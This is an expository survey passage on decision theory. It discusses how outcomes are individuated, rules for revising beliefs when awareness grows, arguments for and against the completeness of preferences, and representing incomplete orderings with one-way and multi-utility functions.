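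### Broome's requirements of indifference

Broome used the charge of emptiness against a popular view of rationality. David Hume held that someone who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not be unreasonable. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes a "moderate Humean" as someone who agrees that no single preference is irrational, but thinks that some combinations are. His argument, which Mamou reconstructs, goes roughly as follows:

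1. For the moderate Humean, preferences are irrational only if they violate a consistency condition such as transitivity.
2. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, no preferences between options that someone could really choose between violate transitivity.
3. To avoid this, the moderate Humean has to limit which differences count.
4. Any such limit implies that some single preference is irrational, which she denies.

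Broome suggests two possible limits. The first treats outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets the modeller split outcomes freely but requires the agent to be indifferent between them when their differences give no rational ground for a preference. Either would restore Maurice's cycle if looking like a coward is no such ground. He would rather turn down Rome and stay home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than turn it down and stay home. If he must also be indifferent between the two ways of staying home, his preferences violate transitivity.

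To apply these limits, someone has to judge what is worth caring about. It may be rational to mind looking greedy and irrational to mind looking cowardly, but the axioms don't distinguish the guest from Maurice. Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" could mean two things. If it means only that the agent's choices cohere with her other attitudes, Broome's rule excludes very little. If it means that those attitudes are justified, the modeller may have to investigate whether politeness was appropriate at this dinner, or even why people should have a custom of politeness. The second reading gives transitivity real content, but then decision theory is no longer neutral about what people should want.

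The philosopher James Dreier objected that a reason someone could have had may not be the reason she did have. Suppose someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each box contains a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive. Her preferences form a cycle, but she doesn't care which box she turned down. Treating the same box as a different outcome depending on which box she turned down would make her preferences transitive, but only by attributing to her a concern she doesn't have.

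Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home means turning down the mountains. If he does, his preferences are rational. If he had never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and did not care, they are irrational. On this view, two outcomes are distinct when the agent prefers one to the other, whether or not he should. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the proposed rules. They would use Broome's only where asking is impractical and the agent's reason is obvious, as it is with the visitor and the cocaine.

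However, Dreier's questions concern choices that nobody could face. Maurice may prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, but he can never choose between them, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home is "home instead of mountaineering". The six outcomes in the table form 15 pairs, of which only three are possible menus. With ten options, splitting produces 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which 45 are possible menus. Completeness requires the agent to rank every pair, but her choices can provide direct evidence about only one pair in 89.

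Mamou also argues that one such question is not enough. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She prefers skiing to staying at home whatever the alternative, so she fails the test Maurice passes, although her choices make just as much sense. She would pass if asked to compare going to Rome when she could have stayed at home with going to Rome when she could not. But then an agent may have to compare every version of every option before she can know whether her preferences are rational, which is a lot of work for a decision about a holiday.

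### Including whatever the agent cares about

In *Why MEU?*, a textbook chapter on maximising expected utility, Wolfgang Schwarz puts no limit on what outcomes may contain. He uses an example from Mark Machina in which a mother can give a treat to her daughter Abbie, give it to her son Ben, or toss a coin. She prefers the coin toss to giving it directly to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", her preference contradicts expected utility theory, because the coin toss is worth the average of the two and an average cannot exceed both. But the mother values fairness, and the outcomes can include it. If she values giving the treat directly to Abbie at 4 and to Ben at 5, and a fair procedure adds 2, the coin toss is worth (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5, which is more than either direct gift.

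Schwarz accepts that any behaviour maximises expected utility for an agent with a basic desire to behave in just that way. He answers the charge that this makes expected utility theory untestable by pointing out that many respectable scientific theories make predictions only in combination with other assumptions. For example, we have good evidence that players at a world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are, and given these assumptions a player's moves can conflict with the theory. This is a good answer, but it means that the evidence about what people want must come from something other than the choices the modeller is trying to explain.

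A more serious problem concerns the lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to measure utility. To measure the mother's utility for an outcome, the modeller would ask her to compare it with a gamble between two others, such as "Abbie gets the treat without a draw" and "Ben gets the treat without a draw". But the gamble is itself a draw, so it cannot lead to either outcome. She can hardly have a preference between a logically impossible gamble and anything else. Schwarz concludes that either completeness or most of the other axioms become highly implausible, and that his approach loses both a popular definition of utility and a popular argument for maximising it.

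Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because it ranks propositions. The proposition "Abbie gets the treat without a draw or Ben gets the treat without a draw" is consistent, so the mother can rank it. But Schwarz admits that preferences between such propositions are even further removed from anything the mother could choose.

### Modelling the context openly

A modeller can keep "an apple" as one outcome and represent the guest's politeness separately, instead of putting the context into the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that adds a function listing the options a norm forbids on each menu, and the agent chooses from the rest. Baccelli and Mongin adapt alpha to this model: if every option permitted on one menu is also permitted on a second, and the agent chooses an option from the second that is permitted on the first, she must also choose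 it from the first.

The guest satisfies this condition, because the norm forbids taking the apple when it is the last piece of fruit. Baccelli and Mongin consider her satisfying it trivial as well, since the condition again does not restrict the two original choices. But it does restrict her other choices. If she takes the apple from a basket that also contains an orange and a pear, she must still take it when the pear is gone, because an orange remains and the norm still permits taking the apple.

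Even so, the modeller needs independent evidence about the norm, because the charge of emptiness applies to norms as well as to outcomes. A modeller who may choose the norm freely can pick one that forbids everything except what the agent actually chose, and then every pattern of single choices satisfies the adapted condition.

An explicit model can also show that a plausible redescription does not work. In Allais's original problem, one of 100 numbered balls determines the prize, in millions of francs:

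| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and D over C. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in the prize for balls 12–100, and within each choice both options give the same prize for those balls. The usual redescription distinguishes winning nothing on ball 11 after choosing B, which brings regret, from winning nothing on it after choosing D, which does not.

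Regret, however, depends on what the other option would have given, which on ball 11 is 100 million in both choices. Suppose prizes of 0, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 10 and 14. The greatest possible regret is then 4 for A and C and 10 for B and D, so someone who minimises her greatest regret chooses A and C. Disappointment explains the choices better because it depends on what the chosen option might have given. The average prize is 139 million for B and 50 million for D, so winning nothing is more disappointing after choosing B. But the value of a prize on one ball then depends on the prizes on other balls, which conflicts with the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that regret preserves the principle but doesn't explain the choices, and that disappointment does the reverse.

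In a reply, Schwarz says he would try to keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead, though he allows that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. On his approach, disappointment is part of the outcome, so the rule still holds. The sure-thing principle still fails when outcomes are described only as sums of money, and predicting choices between sums of money requires knowing how disappointment depends on the gamble.

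### Outcomes nobody had listed

So far the modeller has known about every difference and has only had to decide which to include. But sometimes the agent discovers a possibility she had never considered, which philosophers and economists call awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two kinds, refinement and expansion. Suppose you don't know which film your local cinema is showing, but you think it is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy. If you realise that the language might be easy or difficult, your awareness grows by refinement, and your four possibilities become eight. If you realise instead that the film might be a drama, it grows by expansion, and you add two possibilities to the original four.

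The usual Bayesian rule for learning covers neither case. It tells an agent to rule out possibilities that conflict with her evidence and to scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose the opposite process for expansion. The old possibilities give up some probability to the new ones, but keep their probabilities relative to one another. If s and t are old states with positive probability, and P and P⁺ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, then

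P⁺(s)/P⁺(t) = P(s)/P(t).

In Karni and Vierø's framework, a state specifies what would result from each available act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence increases the number from four to nine. Adding a third act instead increases it from four to eight by splitting each old state in two, and in this case the two new states together have the same probability as the old one. Karni and Vierø also apply the rule to links between known acts and known consequences that the agent had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever.

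One of their examples of a new consequence is Columbus's discovery of a new continent, which he could not have listed as an outcome while looking for a route to India. Suppose he is choosing between a northern and a southern route, and values reaching India at 10 and turning back at 0. The probability is 0.4 that both routes lead to India, 0.3 that only the northern one does, 0.2 that only the southern one does and 0.1 that neither does. The northern route then has an expected value of 7 and the southern route 6.

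Now he learns there might be an unknown continent, which he would value at 30. If the new states have a total probability of 0.2, the probabilities of the old states fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Suppose all of the 0.2 goes to the state in which the southern route leads to the continent and the northern route leads nowhere. The northern route is then worth 5.6 and the southern 4.8 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.8, so he switches to the southern route.

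Karni and Vierø assume that other parts of the agent's ranking stay the same. He ranks lotteries over the old consequences as before, and if two acts have the same consequences in every new state, their ranking depends only on the old states and does not change. Their theory does not determine how much probability the new states should get. They compare this with ordinary Bayesian theory, which does not determine the probabilities an agent starts with. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) generalises the result to cases where discovering a new consequence also rules out some of the old states.

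Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after she told you she had to work late. You think they are twice as likely to be having an affair as to be just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. The suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, and it seems rational to change the ratio.

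Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose you think the film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that its language might be easy or difficult. You realise that the cinema's simple-minded owner would probably choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. If the probability of easy language is 0.9, and the probability of a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.2 given difficult language, the overall probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

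Defenders can reply that in these cases the agent's awareness first grows, with the old ratios intact, and the agent then learns something else. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens at the second stage that would explain the learning. They accept that the rule may be defensible in Karni and Vierø's own setting, but reject it as a general requirement of rationality.

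Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives a pair of cases that are harder to deal with. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, until it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin that you assume has a lion on the tails side, until you realise that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. If each new possibility gets a probability of 0.2, these seem to be the natural responses:

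| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

At first "the singer is a tenant" has the same probability as "the singer is Bob", and "tails" has the same probability as "lion". If every old ratio had to stay the same, these pairs would remain equally probable, leaving no probability for another tenant or for Stonehenge. Steele and Stefánsson have a weaker rule, which preserves the ratio between two old propositions if the new possibility is incompatible with both or does not favour either. It gives the right answer about the shower, although they did not design it for such cases. But it also requires heads and lion to remain equally probable. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and lion each fall to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6, so you would now rather bet on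 tails, although you know that the coin is fair.

The two cases have the same structure beforehand, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can give the natural answer in both. Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, a first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, also thinks that orthodox Bayesianism can handle awareness growth, on the grounds that it is always refinement, in which the agent learns to distinguish possibilities she had lumped together.

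Reverse Bayesianism can give the natural answer in both of Mahtani's cases if the modeller chooses the right list of old states. If the list is "landlord" and "Bob", the other tenant is a new state, and the probabilities of the two old states shrink in the same proportion. If the list is "heads" and "tails", Stonehenge only subdivides tails, and heads stays at 0.5. If the list were "heads" and "lion", the same rule would make the fair coin look biased. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, accordingly separates the change in the agent's set of possibilities from the change in her probabilities, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second.

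## Deciding whether every pair must be ranked

After listing the outcomes, the modeller has to decide whether the agent must rank every pair of them, as completeness requires. The best-known argument against completeness often uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and she prefers neither. Suppose the legal career pays 100,000 euros a year. Raising the salary to 101,000 euros would make the legal career better, but she still wouldn't prefer it to the clarinet.

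Call the legal career L, the same career with the pay rise L+, and the musical career M. The argument, adapted from Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, goes as follows:

1. She does not prefer L to M, or M to L.
2. She prefers L+ to L.
3. She does not prefer L+ to M.
4. If she prefers L+ to L and is indifferent between L and M, she prefers L+ to M.
5. So she is not indifferent between L and M (from 2, 3 and 4).
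6. So she has a preferential gap between L and M, and completeness fails (from 1 and 5).

The first three premises describe the case, and premise 4 relies on transitivity. If L+ ≻ L and L ∼ M, then L+ ≽ L and L ≽ M, so transitivity gives L+ ≽ M. If M ≽ L+ also held, then L ≽ M and M ≽ L+ would give L ≽ L+, which contradicts premise 2. So L+ ≻ M.

For the same reason, she can be indifferent between the clarinet and the legal career at no more than one salary. If she were indifferent at both 90,000 and 110,000 euros, then by transitivity she would be indifferent between the two salaries. Suppose she prefers the clarinet when the law pays less than 80,000 euros, prefers the law when it pays more than 120,000, and has no preference in between. Indifference cannot explain her lack of preference across that whole range.

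Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter offered a version of the argument that they thought did not need transitivity. They assume that L and M are equally good, put L in place of M in premise 3, and conclude that L+ is not better than L, which contradicts premise 2. Raleigh replies that this swap is logically valid only for two names of the same thing, and L and M are different careers. The swap therefore needs the assumption that equally good options are interchangeable in every comparison, which already implies premise 4.

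### Running the argument backwards

Someone who is surer of completeness than of transitivity can use the same three premises to argue against transitivity instead. If the agent must rank L and M and prefers neither, she is indifferent between them. Since she prefers L+ to L but not to M, premise 4 is false, and so is transitivity. A third response, which Raleigh finds in Donald Regan's work, is that a fully rational agent would not have these preferences and would only be unsure how the careers compare.

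Raleigh concludes that the argument gives no reason to reject completeness until someone has given independent reasons for preferring transitivity. Money pumps are the usual reason, but the money-pump argument for transitivity tends to assume completeness. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. Raleigh is right about the logic, but the argument against completeness still forces a choice many modellers would rather avoid. He leans weakly towards keeping transitivity.

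Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much transitivity such arguments need. They also consider changes that make an option slightly worse, or leave it equally good:

| Change to L | What the agent's preferences are like | Condition that rules out L ∼ M |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, L+ | She does not prefer L+ to M | If X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z |
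| Worsening, L− | She does not prefer M to L− | If X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| Neutral variant, L′ | L′ ∼ L, but she prefers L′ to M or M to L′ | If X ∼ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ∼ Z |

In the neutral variant, a music lover is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts. She prefers the second to a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but has no preference between the first and the opera. If indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera. But full transitivity also rules out a gap, because it requires her to prefer the first concert to the opera, just as she prefers the second. So this case cannot show that a transitive ranking has gaps, although the improvement and worsening variants can.

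Van Hees and colleagues then ask what an observer can infer from the first three premises alone. The agent might have the preferences L+ ≻ L, L ∼ M and M ∼ L+. This ranking is complete and has no cycle of strict preferences, so every menu has an option at least as good as all the others. To infer a gap, the observer needs a further condition, and Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, is enough. It is weaker than transitivity and requires that if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. Under this condition there must be a gap somewhere among the three careers, though it may lie between L+ and M rather than between L and M.

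They conclude, surprisingly, that the case may threaten rational choice only if the agent's ranking is complete. The complete ranking above contains the loop L+ ≻ L ∼ M ∼ L+, and money pumps exploit loops that contain a strict preference. Suzumura consistency forbids such loops. Gustafsson disagrees that this makes gaps safe, and has designed a series of offers to exploit agents with gaps. None of this will trouble someone already convinced of transitivity, since for her the first three premises still imply a gap.

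### Four readings of the two careers

Even if the agent sincerely says that she prefers neither career to the other, with or without the pay rise, at least four accounts of her situation are possible.

| Reading | How the two careers compare | Is the ranking complete? |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | Neither is better and they are not equally good | No |
| Parity | They stand in a fourth relation, "on a par" | No |
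| Vagueness | One of the three usual relations holds, but it is indeterminate which | Yes |
| Ignorance | One of the three usual relations holds, but she does not know which | Yes |

Raz held that there is a true gap. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, explains that on this account it is simply false that one career is better than the other, that it is worse, or that the two are equally good. The game theorist Robert Aumann took a similar view of preferences in a 1962 paper on utility theory without completeness. He thought the completeness axiom, like other axioms, describes real people badly, but is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

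The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds, but thinks the careers are still comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes her argument, which compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to this last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable but very different things incomparable. Mozart must therefore be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

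This reasoning resembles the argument that adding one hair never stops a bald man from being bald, so someone who thinks comparability has a blurred boundary need not accept it. Parity is also a gap in the formal language used here, because neither option is at least as good as the other. The difference between parity and other gaps matters mainly for justifying a choice. Chang thinks only a positive relation between the options can justify choosing one of them, and parity is such a relation. A modeller who requires only that the chosen option be no worse than the others has little use for the distinction.

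Two careers can also be on a par without anyone's preferences having gaps. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either to the other. One person could then prefer a career in law and another a career as a clarinettist, and both could have complete rankings without making a mistake.

### Vagueness and Sartre's student

John Broome thinks cases like this involve only vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases because we could draw the line at various numbers of hairs, and "better" may have them too. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he calls each acceptable way of drawing the line a sharpening and counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

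Suppose each sharpening sets a salary somewhere between 80,000 and 120,000 euros above which the legal career is better than the musical one. At 100,000 euros, the legal career is better on some sharpenings and the musical career is better on others, so neither is definitely better. But on every sharpening, one of them is at least as good as the other. Completeness is therefore definitely true, even though no particular ranking of the two careers is definitely true.

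Broome thinks this explains why the legal career seems to compare better with the clarinet as its salary rises. At 110,000, the legal career is better than the clarinet on every sharpening on which it is better at 90,000, and on some others too. If both salaries fell in the middle of a true gap, the legal career would have the same standing relative to the clarinet at each. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive, because a theory of gaps could add degrees in some other way.

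Broome once made a more ambitious argument, based on his "collapsing principle". It implied that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. This would rule out true gaps with vague edges. Luke Elson's counterexample is that he likes to take his holidays in large countries but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better. But if we draw the line so that France isn't large, the two are equally good, so France isn't definitely better. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, and Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness reading without it.

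Looking at two choices together is a better way to tell vagueness from a true gap. Broome adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French Forces in Britain. On the first day, the student can leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he leaves, so he makes the dangerous journey when he could have made the safe one.

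If there is a true gap between staying and each of the journeys, both choices were permissible. If there is only vagueness, each sharpening either ranks the safe journey above staying or ranks staying above the dangerous journey. So the student definitely chose wrongly on one of the two days, although there may be no fact about which. Broome takes this to favour vagueness, because he thinks the student went wrong. Someone who thinks the student was entitled to change his mind will not be persuaded. Even on Broome's account, it does not follow that the student ought to stay on the second day.

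### Not knowing what one prefers

Not knowing enough about the careers does not explain why the pay rise fails to sway the agent. Suppose the clarinet is worth 7 to her and the law is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4. Both have an expected value of 7, so if the pay rise adds 0.1, an agent who maximises expected utility will prefer L+ to M. She might also want a trial year in a law firm, since finding out what the law is worth before choosing would raise her expected value from 7 to 8.5. If she still has no preference after learning everything relevant, ignorance about the careers is not the reason.

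She might instead not know her own ranking. In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) argue that everyone, even an irrational person, has complete preferences. On their view, to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more, which is how Finnish and Mandarin speakers would naturally put it. They also think that comparative words obey a general rule, which is roughly that if two things are not equally F, one of them is more F. For example, it seems safe to infer from "this cheese isn't as good as that one" that the second is better. They defend the rule at length in a companion paper, *The Case for Comparability* (2020). It follows that the agent either likes one career more or likes both equally, even if she doesn't know which.

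In *In defense of value incomparability*, Carlson and Risberg (2024) answer the arguments by Dorr and colleagues that assume anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Dorr and colleagues' view also faces a difficulty about preference. If preferring is liking more, and "more" is transitive, then everyone's preferences are transitive. Dorr and colleagues accept this. But people often give intransitive answers when asked to compare holiday packages, so they must say that some of these answers do not express preferences. They may be right about the English word "prefer", but a modeller who wants to predict what people say or choose would then need another word for whatever produces those answers.

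### Which gaps can an agent close?

The logician Sven Ove Hansson classifies gaps by how the agent could resolve them, which is often more useful to a modeller than deciding between the four readings.

Some gaps can be resolved in exactly one way. Someone who only wants to pay as little as possible may have no opinion about whether twelve payments of 83 euros are better than one payment of 990 until she works out that the twelve payments total 996. She then prefers the single payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that observation or introspection can also uncover such a ranking. The agent with the two careers has a gap of this kind if she merely doesn't know her own ranking.

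Other gaps can be resolved in several ways, and nothing about the agent yet determines which. If she has settled only that L+ ≻ L, she could adopt any of five complete and transitive rankings, because M could go above L+, level with it, between L+ and L, level with L, or below L. If the gap comes from vagueness, there is similarly one ranking for each sharpening. Chang's account of hard choices also allows more than one resolution, because a person can commit herself to either of two options that are on a par and so give herself a new reason to choose it. None of the five rankings makes all of the first three premises true, so resolving the gap means giving up at least one of the attitudes that led to it.

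Finally, some gaps seem impossible to resolve. The Encyclopedia's examples include ranking the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. The agent finds no common basis for comparing the two losses, and she would consider any ranking she adopted arbitrary. A complete ranking is still logically possible, since any preorder can be extended to a complete one.

### Completeness without a stored list

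In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson suggests that to have a preference between two options is to be disposed to rank them in a certain way if one were to compare them. This is his reply to the objection that completeness requires too much of a finite mind. If options differ in ten features, each present or absent, there are 1,024 options and 523,776 pairs. Nobody has an opinion about every pair, but on Gustafsson's account complete preferences don't require one. An agent who gives each feature a score and adds up the scores of the features an option has can rank every pair using ten numbers, just as a calculator can find any sum without storing the sum of every pair of numbers.

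This answers the objection about storage, but it doesn't show that the agent's method ranks every pair. A calculator also has a method for division, but it returns an error when someone divides by zero. Similarly, the flat-hunter who compares rent and commute has a good method that gives no ranking for some pairs. For those pairs, she is disposed to remain undecided. Gustafsson's own example of a gap is someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and his argument that such gaps are irrational relies on exploitation, not on the calculator.

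An agent who deliberates can also reach different answers on different occasions. Suppose she ranks a, b and c by whichever of the three criteria in the majority-rule example comes to mind, each with probability one third. She then chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability two thirds. Dorr and colleagues consider an account on which someone prefers the option she is more disposed to choose. On that account, this agent's preferences are complete, but they form a cycle and so violate transitivity.

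Sartre's student may think for weeks, find no ranking, and then leave because he has to do something. Leaving doesn't show that he ranked the options, since agents with gaps in their preferences can also choose. If he would have stayed or left just as readily had the route been slightly safer, we shouldn't infer a ranking from his choice. Gustafsson uses this insensitivity to small changes to distinguish gaps from indifference. He treats two options as equally good if slightly worsening either one would always make the agent prefer the other.

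Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, offer a different defence of completeness, using two principles about risk to argue against many gaps in moral and prudential value. Under the first, one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Under the second, a lottery is better than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

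To see how gaps can bring these principles into conflict, imagine a parent who cares about two children and has a gap between the two careers for each of them. A coin toss determines what happens:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Both children become lawyers, with a pay rise | Both become clarinettists, with a pay rise |
| Second | The elder becomes a lawyer, the younger a clarinettist | The elder becomes a clarinettist, the younger a lawyer |

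Under either lottery, each child has an even chance of each career, but only the first adds a pay rise, so the principle about prospects favours the first. In any outcome of the first lottery, compared with any outcome of the second, one child has the same career with more money, and the other has a different career that is neither better nor worse. If that makes the outcomes as a whole incomparable, no outcome of the first lottery is better than any outcome of the second, and the other principle implies that the first lottery is not better. Completeness removes the conflict, but so does giving up either principle. Defenders of gaps might say that a lottery can be better because of the chances it gives each child, even if no single outcome is better.

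### When it is safe to assume completeness

Often a modeller doesn't need to know whether the agent's preferences have gaps. If someone is choosing among five objects and prefers one of them to all the others, how she ranks the other four doesn't affect her choice. More generally, a modeller can safely assume completeness if every way of filling the gaps gives the same answer to the modeller's question. For example, L isn't the best option in any of the five rankings of L, L+ and M, so the modeller can predict that the agent won't choose it from a menu of all three. Assuming completeness is also fairly safe when one criterion decides everything, or when the agent has the time and information to work out a ranking that her priorities already determine.

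A modeller who assumes that the agent switches from the clarinet to the law once the law pays 100,000 euros will predict her choice correctly at 60,000 and 150,000. Between 80,000 and 120,000, the assumption is too precise. It implies that a rise from 99,500 to 100,500 would change her choice, when she might have chosen either career at either salary. If she takes the law at 90,000 one year and turns it down for the clarinet at 110,000 the next, the modeller has to record a mistake or a change of taste, although her attitudes may not have changed.

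The assumption can also misdescribe a refusal to compare. Raz discusses people who are indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In a complete ranking, turning down the money means a month together is worth at least as much as the sum, and the modeller could look for the price at which they would accept. Raz thinks this gets their attitude wrong, because refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what it takes to be a companion and does not amount to claiming that companionship is worth more.

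## Representing an incomplete ordering with numbers

An ordinary utility function cannot represent an incomplete ordering. A modeller who still wants numbers can either keep a single function and weaken the conditions it must meet, or use several functions together.

### A utility function that works in one direction

A one-way utility function gives equal numbers to options between which the agent is indifferent, and gives X a higher number than Y whenever X ≻ Y. The converses don't hold, so X may have a higher number than Y even though the agent doesn't prefer X. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of such functions for lotteries. Economists now usually call them Richter–Peleg representations, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, who studied them in other settings a few years later.

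If we score each of the three flats by how many flats it is at least as good as, the scores are not an ordinary utility function, but they are a one-way function. Flat X gets 2 and Y and Z get 1 each, which is enough because the flat-hunter's only strict preference is for X over Y. The method works for any preorder on a finite set, because if A ≻ B, the count for A includes every option in the count for B and also A itself.

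However, the numbers don't show where the gaps are. Y and Z would both get 1 if the flat-hunter were indifferent between them, and X gets more than Z although she doesn't prefer it. If three options have the numbers 2, 1 and 0, seven preorders fit, ranging from a complete ranking to a gap between every pair. The numbers do guarantee that the agent prefers nothing on a menu to the option with the highest number, since anything she preferred would have a higher one.

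A one-way function doesn't require transitivity either. Suppose an analyst knows that someone prefers a to b and b to c, but not how she compares a with c. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c fits what the analyst knows. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro 2021, revised August 2026) works out exactly when such numbers exist. If there are countably many options, they exist if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no loop of weak preferences contains a strict preference. This rules out the coffee drinker, whose indifference between neighbouring cups would require all 1,000 to have the same number.

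With uncountably many options there is a further condition. After adding the comparisons that transitivity implies, there must be a countable list of yes-or-no tests such that:

- if Y passes a test, so does everything at least as good as Y;
- if X ≻ Y, then X passes some test that Y fails.

We then get a one-way function by giving each option 1/2 for passing the first test, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, and adding these up. Lexicographic preferences on the plane have no such list of tests, and the proof that they have no ordinary utility function also shows that they have no one-way function.

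### Several functions at once

A multi-utility representation preserves the gaps in an incomplete ordering by using a set of functions, such that X ≽ Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y. The agent is indifferent if all the functions give X and Y equal numbers. She strictly prefers X if none gives it a lower number and at least one gives it a higher number. If one function puts X higher and another puts Y higher, she has a gap in her preferences, or "reserves a judgment", as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) puts it. For the flat-hunter, two functions are enough, one for low rent and one for a short commute.

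Every preorder can be represented by a set of functions, with X ≽ Y exactly when every function gives X at least as high a number as Y. One such set has a function for each option Z, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as Z and 0 to the rest. If X ≽ Y, transitivity ensures that X gets 1 whenever Y does. If X is not at least as good as Y, the function for Y gives 1 to Y and 0 to X. This construction works even for lexicographic preferences on the plane, but it needs one function per option and doesn't determine how to rank lotteries.

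More useful representations have functions with a natural meaning. Suppose an agent scores three careers for fulfilment and pay, and is sure only that the weight on fulfilment should be somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to pay. It is enough to check the two extremes:

| Career | Fulfilment, pay | Total with weights (0.4, 0.6) | Total with weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
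| A+ | (0, 11) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |

A+ has a higher total than A in both columns, so the agent prefers it. B has a lower total than both in one column and a higher total than both in the other, so she has a gap between B and each of them. The small-improvement argument relies on this pattern. For her to prefer A to B, an improvement in pay would have to raise A's pay score to 15 or more. She would prefer B if A's pay score were 6⅔ or less, and she would have a gap at any score in between.

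Adding the two columns gives 10 for A, 11 for A+ and 10 for B. The sum is a one-way function, but it wrongly suggests that the agent considers A and B equally good and A+ better than B.

Treating the totals as utilities also lets us rank lotteries. An 80 per cent chance of A+ and a 20 per cent chance of B has an expected utility of 6.08 with the first weights and 4.72 with the second. Both are higher than A's utility with the same weights, so the agent prefers the lottery to getting A for sure. She accepts some risk of getting B, although she can't rank B against A. If the chance of B rises above about 23 per cent, the lottery's expected utility falls below A's with the first weights, and she can't rank the lottery against A.

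### The expected multi-utility theorem

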